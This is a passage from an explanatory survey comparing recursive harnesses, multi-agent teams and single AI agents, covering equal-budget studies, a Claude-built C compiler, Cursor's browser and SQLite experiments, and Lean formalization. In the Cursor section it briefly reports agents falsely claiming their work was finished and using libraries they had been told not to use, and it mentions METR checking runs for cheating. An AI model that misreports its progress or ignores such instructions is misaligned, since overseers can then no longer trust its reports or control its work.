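With ten possible answers, blind guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues suspected that the single-context model had learned shortcuts, and tested this by planting some. In one experiment, the result of an early subproblem always matched the final answer during training. When they removed this match, the single-context model still copied the early result 93 percent of the time and was right 7 percent of the time. The recursive model was right 87 percent of the time, because its context did not include the early result when it worked out the final answer.

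This result gives a second reason for using clean contexts in the million-step puzzle. Sinha and colleagues had found that a record of past mistakes leads a model to make more, and here even a record without mistakes misled it. But clean contexts help only when the subproblems are similar to those in training. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest calculations because some of the individual contexts were longer than any in training.

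*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reported the same pattern in November for a pretrained model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the recursive harness, performance on long tasks rose along with performance on short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks in training, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones.

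They used only one level of calls, which they describe as no less powerful than several. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a fixed depth adds nothing to good notes, because the theorem applies to systems in which each part can store only a limited amount of text. Their harness can keep any amount in Python variables, so ordinary code can do the bookkeeping that would otherwise need many levels of calls.

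### Finding the decomposition

The theorem about recursion starts from a computer program that already solves the problem and breaks its operation into small questions. It doesn't help find that program, so an agent that doesn't know why customers can't pay on the theatre's website has no procedure to break up. The proof also assumes that the model answers every small question correctly. Discarding an instance's intermediate work keeps the mistakes in it out of other contexts, but a wrong answer still goes back to the instance that asked the question, and errors compound over a long chain as they would in a single context.

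Much of the plan in the experiments also came from outside the models. The logic-puzzle model learned from the steps of a standard search algorithm, and the Go models learned from an exact solver. The models that evaluated expressions learned from calculations that a program had divided correctly.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such help by giving GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. In one condition, the prompt also explained how to divide the problems.

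| Problems | Model alone | Recursive harness | Harness with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In chess and logic, the model did very well in the harness without hints about how to divide the work. In mathematics and computer science, without hints, it failed to solve most of the problems in the harness that it could solve alone. With hints, it solved about six times as many mathematics problems in the harness as without them, but only 6 percentage points more than it solved alone.

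## Teams against single agents on equal budgets

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search the web at the same time. It reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2 percent better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting up the work, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

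The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic estimated, according to a summary by Constellation Research, that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic said teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A single agent given the same number of tokens would not necessarily have matched the team, because it might have filled its context window first. Only a comparison on equal token budgets can show whether the organization itself helps.

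### Five structures on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and budget of reasoning tokens. The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 combinations of one model, one structure and one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

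Besides the single agent, the researchers tested four kinds of team. *Independent* copies work alone, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator that assigns parts of the task and checks the results. A *decentralized* team has no orchestrator, and all its agents debate one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets subagents exchange some messages directly. The table shows the average share of tasks completed for three of the five structures.

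| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent copies | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

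Compared with the single agent, team performance ranged from 80.8 percent higher for centralized teams in finance to 70.0 percent lower for independent copies in Minecraft. Decentralized teams did best on office tasks and web research, where they beat the single agent by 5.6 and 9.2 percent. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, performance was 0.3 percent lower than the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues traced the differences to how well the tasks divide. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. Crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the grid, and craft. A centralized team gave the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to different agents, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.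 The agents spent much of their budget on messages about a job that one of them could have done alone.

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about 24 for a team of three to a projected 69 for a team of six. On a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has little left for its own reasoning.

The crafting tasks are sequential and short. The reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, a small fraction of a modern context window. The experiment is good evidence that dividing a small sequential job wastes effort, but it did not test projects too long for one agent.

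The budgets may also have been less equal than the researchers intended. Teams whose members communicated had about the same average success rate as single agents, but only about a fifth to a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Those teams must therefore have used roughly three to five times as many tokens in total, so the equal budget seems to cover reasoning but not everything the agents read and sent. The extra tokens make the teams' losses look worse, and may account for part of their gain in finance.

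Kim and colleagues also estimated how much coordination failures multiply through a team's work, relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent copies and 4.4 for centralized teams, where the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer. These factors come from an analysis of the agents' logs and measure extra work, not wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so if a single agent failed half its tasks, a team would fail about 55 to 65 percent. The harness also did not use voting or testing to select among the independent copies' answers, which repeated sampling needs to work.

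### The 45 percent threshold

From these results, Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb: extra agents are unlikely to help on tasks that a single agent already completes more than about 45 percent of the time. The number comes from a regression, an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. Let $a$ be the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and $P$ the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the part of the equation that contains the number of agents is

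$$0.040\,a - 0.236\,aP = a\,(0.040 - 0.236\,P).$$

More agents raise the predicted success rate when the bracket is positive, that is, when $P$ is below $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45 percent. Such a threshold is plausible, because an agent that usually succeeds leaves a team little to gain, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

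The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 coefficient has a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155. Varying that coefficient alone across its interval would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it.

The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the term $aP$, on which the threshold depends, was no longer statistically significant. Single-agent success on its own remained significant, and they count this as support for the threshold. But its coefficient is positive mainly because every system does better on tasks that a single agent can usually do.

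The 45 percent threshold did better in a direct check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each score was based on just 20 tasks. A single-agent success rate below 45 percent does not guarantee that a team will do better. Single agents averaged 34 percent on Terminal-Bench, but centralized teams did worse. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

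The full regression explained only 37.3 percent of the variation in success rates on held-back configurations (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added little. The full regression was better at ranking structures. It identified the best one for 87 percent of held-back configurations, compared with 20 percent for random choice, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

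Even if the threshold is right, it applies to a particular model on a particular task. A model that no longer benefits from a team on one benchmark may fail most of the time on a harder one, and a team could help it there.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that messages put teams at a disadvantage in principle. Call the correct answer $Y$, everything a single agent can read $C$, and the messages that team members pass on $M$. The team writes its messages on the basis of $C$, so they can be informative about $Y$ only through $C$. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, then gives

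$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of a file, for example, can't reveal more about the answer than the file does. Now take the best possible rule for guessing the answer from the messages. An agent with the full context could write the same messages for itself and apply the same rule, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

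The inequality is correct, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computation. Messages can help a real team by adding computation, even when they add no information. Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to 3,233. The number determines the answer, so in the theorem's sense the question already contains all the information. A message that reads "61" adds none, but it saves the reader most of the computation, because one division then gives the other factor, 53. A single agent's written reasoning can't add information to the question either, but in Tran and Kiela's own experiment single agents did much better when they could reason for longer.

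The argument also assumes that the messages contain only information derived from $C$. If a subagent searches the web or runs a test program, its report contains new evidence, and the inequality no longer applies. A single agent could run the same searches, and in theory could play every member of the team in turn, but it would then have to find the relevant lines in a context that held all the results. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models read long contexts imperfectly. When an agent uses only part of its context, the theorem does not establish whether that part is more informative than a team's messages.

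In their experiment, they gave every system the same budget of *thinking tokens*, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Four models answered questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several linked facts. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

- In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in order.
- In a subtask team, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
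- In a role team, agents act as solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic.
- In a debate, two agents answer and then criticize each other.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows average accuracy over the models and datasets.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
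| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

None of the systems can reason usefully on a budget of 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team by at least 3 points, but at 10,000 it led three of them by less than one point. A single agent therefore makes better use of a small budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate beat the single agent on MuSiQue by 47.0 to 41.9 percent at 5,000 tokens. The single agent reached 45.5 percent when the prompt asked it to consider different readings of the question first, so part of that gap was not due to teamwork.

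Tran and Kiela also examined the questions on which the sequential team and the single agent differed. When both used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often led it away from the question. In 23 of the team's 124 losses, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

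To see when a team would outperform a single agent, the researchers damaged the text that a Qwen model had to read. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70 percent the sequential team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences never made the team better than the single agent. The result at 70 percent is weak evidence about long projects, because an agent working on one rarely has to read text that is mostly random. The questions also had short answers and required no tools.

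### Small models against a larger one

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a team of weaker models can replace a stronger one. It uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights). In the small team, an 8B orchestrator could call on three 8B subagents to search the web, run Python code and read files, respectively. The 32B model worked alone and used the tools itself. In the results below, the single agents and the orchestrator reason at length before acting, but the subagents do not.

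| Benchmark | One 8B agent | 8B team | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (everyday tasks with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The small team tied with the 32B agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and scored slightly lower on the other three tests. The AIME scores are consistent with a 60-problem test, which would make the team's lead six problems, and that could be due to chance. The team's 13-point gain over a single 8B agent on GPQA is more convincing.

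Extra tokens don't explain these results. The team used about 9,000 to 12,000 tokens per question, compared with 19,500 for the single 8B agent. A single agent rereads its whole history after every tool call, while the team's orchestrator reads a compact record of the results so far.

But Żywot and colleagues did not give this record to the single agents, so it is hard to credit teamwork for the teams' results. One agent with the same notes might have done as well. The best teams also delegated very little. When the orchestrator reasoned at length, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, so the system was close to a single agent that plans carefully and consults a helper once.

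The orchestrator mattered more than the subagents. On GAIA, the team's score rose from 12.7 to 23.0 percent when only the orchestrator reasoned at length, and to 15.8 percent when only the subagents did. With a reasoning orchestrator, the team scored 23.0 percent when its subagents had 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 percent when they had 32 billion. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such a system more than the workers do. Their results support this for the orchestrator's reasoning, but less for its size. When every agent reasoned, a team made up entirely of 8-billion-parameter models scored 24.8 percent, while teams with a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored between 21.2 and 23.6 percent.

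Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. They built centralized teams from a strong and a weak model from the same company, and in all three model families the teams did better when the strong model ran the subagents rather than the orchestrator. This may be because subagents in web research have to search, read and judge what they find, and a good plan cannot make up for a weak model doing that work. The subagents in the Qwen3 teams mostly made single tool calls.

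### A team or more effort

In October 2026, Vals AI published a comparison on larger jobs with more recent models. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and with up to five subagents at a time. Browser agents tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Vals AI also varied the *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model thinks.

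| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The only statistically significant difference in score was Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4). That gain came well above Kim and colleagues' threshold, although a share of passed checks is not the same as a share of completed tasks.

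Raising the effort of a single Sol agent from medium to maximum added 11.4 points, more than the team did. It also cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the medium-effort team, and took three times as long. Vals AI did not run a single agent at the team's exact price. A straight line between the two single-agent results gives about 83.5 percent at $3.07, close to the team's 84.9, so any advantage the team has in score at equal cost is probably small, though it is clearly faster.

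Switching to a stronger model was a better use of money than giving the weaker one a large budget. Opus alone at medium effort scored 91.5 percent for $4.08. Sol's best team scored about the same but cost more than twice as much.

Most of the teams' extra cost came from repeated input, because the harness resends each subagent's whole context to the model on every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents processed a median of 224 million repeated tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

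The two models also organized their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided up the application within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually first wrote down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. That plan could keep the work of the theatre's seating and payment subagents consistent, but waiting for each wave to finish made the Opus teams slower than a single agent.

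Anthropic now advises many of its customers to use fewer subagents. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes comparisons at several companies between a design with one subagent per subject and a single agent with *skills*, sets of instructions that it loads as needed. The single agent did better, often at lower cost. When a customer returns an item, for example, the agent may need the order history, the current cart and the product catalog, and each handoff to a subagent loses some of this information. Coding agents lose even more, nearly half their capability, when two of them share a job, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

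Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends moving the work of planners and subject specialists into the main agent. It still recommends subagents when tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions, and when an agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up. Neither article gives figures for the comparisons, which come mostly from customer service and other business uses. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents also fails when the context is overfull, which is more likely in a software project that takes weeks than in a customer service conversation about a return.

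## Agent teams on large software projects

Most tasks in the equal-budget comparisons were short enough for one agent to finish, but larger projects produce far more text than a context window can hold. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project that took sixteen agents two weeks. Carlini wanted a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. It had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is written mostly in C.

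The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. The compiler built a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on three types of processor. It also compiled several large open-source programs and the game Doom, and passed about 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

### Fresh contexts and shared files

The harness runs each agent in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever one ends. Each session begins with an empty context and the same instructions, which tell the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the current one, work out what to do next, and keep going until the compiler is perfect. Because the project's files are the only record of earlier sessions, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. Agents stuck on a bug often also kept a list of failed approaches.

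In this way the project outlasted any single context. The agents wrote 140 million tokens in total, or about 70,000 per session. The method doesn't require a team, since a single agent could have run the same sessions one after another in about 32 weeks instead of two. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design, but one agent could take on those jobs in turn.

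With sixteen agents, the harness also has to keep them from doing the same work twice. They share a *repository*, a store of code that records every change, and each agent works on its own copy. Before starting a task, an agent claims it by adding a text file named after it to the repository. If two agents claim the same task, the repository accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to choose another task. When an agent finishes, it combines its changes with the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim. The team has no orchestrator and no other way to communicate. Each agent chooses its own tasks, usually picking what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

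### The bug that stopped all sixteen

Splitting the work among sixteen agents worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

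Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Each agent tested different files, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

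So a person found the decomposition that let the team make progress again, and it depended on a finished compiler that could already do the job. People also supplied most of the verifier. Carlini writes that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He designed the tests to print only a few lines, so that their output wouldn't fill an agent's context. He also added an option to run a small sample of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. The $20,000 covers the use of the model but not his time.

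### The same project with earlier models

Carlini had tried the project with each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 got as far as compiling Linux, then stalled because new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded. For example, one early stage of starting Linux on a PC needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so they used GCC for that stage.

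A simple model shows why more agents might not get past such a point. Suppose that each change removes one fault and introduces $b$ new ones on average. After $c$ changes, the number of faults has fallen by

$$c\,(1-b).$$

More agents make more changes, which raises $c$. But as a program grows, each change can affect more of it, so $b$ tends to rise, and once $b$ reaches 1, making more changes no longer improves the program. Good tests lower $b$ by rejecting harmful changes. Carlini added stricter tests near the end of the project, when agents had started to break old features often. A better model also lowers $b$, because it makes fewer mistakes.

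The results fit the view that a more capable model raises the limit of what a team can do. But there were only a few runs, and Carlini doesn't give the team sizes or budgets for the earlier models, so some of the improvement may have come from a better harness or more computation. He also didn't test whether sixty agents running Opus 4.5 could have matched sixteen running Opus 4.6.

### From equal peers to planners and workers

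Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried much larger teams. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin describes hundreds of agents building a web browser from scratch. He had started with a single Opus 4.5 agent, which he told to write a plan and then repeatedly prompted to keep going. Lin writes in a second article, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that the agent lost track of its work and often reported success long before it was finished.

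Lin's first team, like Carlini's, was a group of equals. The agents kept a shared file that listed what each was doing, and had to lock the file before changing it. They held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents got through only as much work as one to three. Lin then let them write without a lock as long as the file had not changed since they last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

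Carlini's agents were equal peers too, and they built a working compiler. One likely reason is that each task had its own claim file, so an agent that claimed one task didn't stop other agents from claiming the rest. The compiler's failing tests also gave the agents clear targets. Cursor's early instructions were much vaguer, and agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent a lot of time on obscure features.

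Lin's next design had a planner, a lead agent that started workers, and a judge that decided after each round whether to continue. It solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the round was over. Having the lead agent do the planning too made the system more flexible but overloaded that agent. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself, and reported that the work was finished when it wasn't.

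In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can assign part of the project to another planner, which can divide its part further. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers. It then reports the result to its planner, along with any concerns and unexpected findings, so the planner can change course during the work. Lin removed an agent that checked all changes before they entered the shared code, because it slowed down hundreds of workers.

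Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. After he dropped the rule, the number of errors stayed low and roughly constant, because agents fixed old errors about as fast as they made new ones. He suggests a separate cleanup before release. Carlini had instead tightened his checks, but his team of agents was much smaller.

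The browser run lasted about a week and produced over a million lines of code. Lin reports that the agents needed no help once it had started. Between runs, however, people rewrote the instructions. An early version had a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. He also had to name the libraries the agents must not use, because they had relied on some despite being told to build everything from scratch.

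In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a post about Lin's article, Simon Willison recalls his recent prediction that somebody would build a full browser, mostly with AI, by 2029. Cursor's agents did not build a full browser. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin calls their browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software."

### A database built from its manual

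That third article describes a better-controlled experiment. Lin gave teams of agents the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to write the program in Rust. The agents had no internet access and could not see SQLite's code or tests. He scored their databases on millions of queries from a test suite he had not told them about. Each combination of models worked once in the old harness and once in a new one, with the same time limit.

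After four hours, the new harness had reached 73 to 85 percent, depending on the models, and the old one 11 to 77 percent. All the teams using the new harness later reached 100 percent. The table compares the two harnesses when Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, filled every role. A *conflict* occurs when two agents make incompatible changes.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
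| Conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Software packages | 54 | 9 |

Lin stopped the old run before its second hour was up. The new run reached 80 percent in four hours.

Much of the difference came from how the agents shared decisions. In the old harness, two planners could unknowingly design the same part in different ways, and the Grok team ended up with three SQL packages. In the new one, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and the code links to the decisions it relies on. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the links show which code has to change. A neutral agent resolves conflicts between workers, who had tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. Each agent also starts with a short guide in which earlier agents recorded what had surprised them.

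This is good evidence that organization can improve a team's results without better models. It also shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of quality. With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines and the new one 9,908.

In two of the four combinations, a strong model planned and a cheaper one, Composer 2.5, did the work. The team with Opus 4.8 as planner cost $1,339, while the team that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565. Lin concludes that a large project needs the best models for only a few steps, such as first dividing the work and making the main design decisions. But Composer performs about as well as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, so it is not a weak model.

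Lin suspects that the planners and workers succeed more because they have separate contexts than because they work at the same time. A single agent has to remember the overall goal while it handles details, and it tends to lose track of one or the other. Separate contexts keep code out of the planner's context and let each worker ignore the rest of the project. If Lin is right, one agent could get much of the same benefit by planning and working in separate contexts, one after another, as in the recursive systems described earlier.

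### How far single agents have come

Single agents have also improved quickly. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's 50 percent time horizons as about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the last two models in Carlini's comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, a harness that doubled an agent's horizon would equal about four months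 of model progress.

A compiler that can build Linux would take a person far longer than 12 hours, but this doesn't mean that the team had a time horizon of months. If each of the 2,000 sessions did two hours of an engineer's work, together they would have done 4,000 hours, about two working years, without any session going beyond what Opus 4.6 could usually do alone. But every session had to build on the code that earlier ones had left, so the project falls between METR's two examples, the thousand separate mathematics problems and the long debugging job.

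METR also applies a stricter standard than a single success. Its agents attempt each task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Nobody writes new tests mid-run to help a stuck agent. That kind of human help may be hard to replace. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

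Models can now rebuild some fairly large programs without human help. METR and the research group Epoch AI created MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce an existing program without seeing its source code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56 percent, but that every model failed on the most complex programs.

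The models may have seen the original programs in training, but they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had apparently seen. The same doubt applies to the compiler and the database, since C compilers and SQLite are old, widely used and open source. All the projects also had an existing program or a detailed manual to define success, which a new product usually lacks.

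Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model, working as a single agent, stayed coherent over billions of tokens, about as much text as all of Carlini's sessions processed together. This claim is based on early users' impressions from more than 20 billion tokens of practical tasks, not on a controlled measurement. If it is correct, a single agent may now be able to handle some projects that needed a team or a long series of fresh sessions in early 2026.

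### Testing whether hierarchy lengthens tasks

METR's horizons cannot separate a team's contribution from a single agent's, because each one describes a model together with the harness METR chose for it. One harness, ReAct, is a plain loop of actions and results, while another, Triframe, calls an advisor subagent before every action. METR (2026) reports that neither Claude Code nor Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer horizon than METR's own harnesses did. Claude Code can start subagents, as Willison mentions, but METR compared whole products and did not isolate that feature.

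A direct test would run the same model as a single agent and as a team with planners and workers. The single agent should have progress notes and fresh contexts like Carlini's, because otherwise the team might do better only because it can work beyond the limit of one context window. Both systems would need the same total budget, instructions and tests, with no human help during the run. The tasks should range from hours to months of human work and consist of steps that depend on one another. Some should be too long for the single agent to complete. Researchers could then estimate a time horizon for each system.

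Comparing both systems on the same tasks would also avoid one weakness of METR's figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, both horizons would be too, and their ratio would not change. Task length also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

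Such a test would be expensive. To tell apart two systems with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, researchers need roughly

$$n = 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each, if they want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For success rates of 50 and 65 percent, that is about 170 runs per system, and more if runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At 251 dollars a run, the price of rebuilding the biology program, each system would cost about 43,000 dollars to test. At the price of the compiler, it would cost 3.4 million.

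Each existing comparison leaves out part of this design. Vals AI used 50 web application tasks that a single agent could already do quite well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in several harnesses and found that, for a given model, the choice of harness changed the success rate by at most 8 percentage points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. It did not test whether a hierarchy helps more as tasks get longer.

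In Cursor's experiment, Lin also had Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each build the database alone. According to The Decoder, the solo runs cost $5,153 for Opus and $20,057 for Fable, while the teams in which the same models planned and Composer did the work cost $1,339 and $2,234. The teams were cheaper at least partly because Composer's tokens cost much less, so these figures don't show how much the hierarchy itself saved. Lin graded the solo runs only informally and drew no conclusion about their quality. Cursor has published the database that Opus built alone, so others could score it on the same test suite.

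## Agent teams that formalize mathematics

People had to collect or write most of the tests for the C compiler, but mathematics already has *proof checkers*, which work on any proof. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a special programming language and accepts it only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. *Formalizing* a proof means rewriting it in such a language. In 2026, teams of agents formalized a graduate textbook, Fermat's Last Theorem and a classification whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

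### A theorem as a contract

All these teams used Lean, the proof checker from the earlier experiments on programs with proofs. Proofs written for people skip the obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include them, so formalizing used to take years. Fifteen people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification (Han, 2026, *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*).

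Formalizing mathematics divides unusually well among agents. Lean accepts or rejects each piece, so a faulty proof never gets into the shared result, however many attempts an agent needs. The statement of a theorem also specifies exactly what other agents may rely on. If one agent proves a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) for whole numbers and another applies it to fractions, Lean rejects the second proof, whereas the theatre's subagents could disagree about pence and pounds without noticing.

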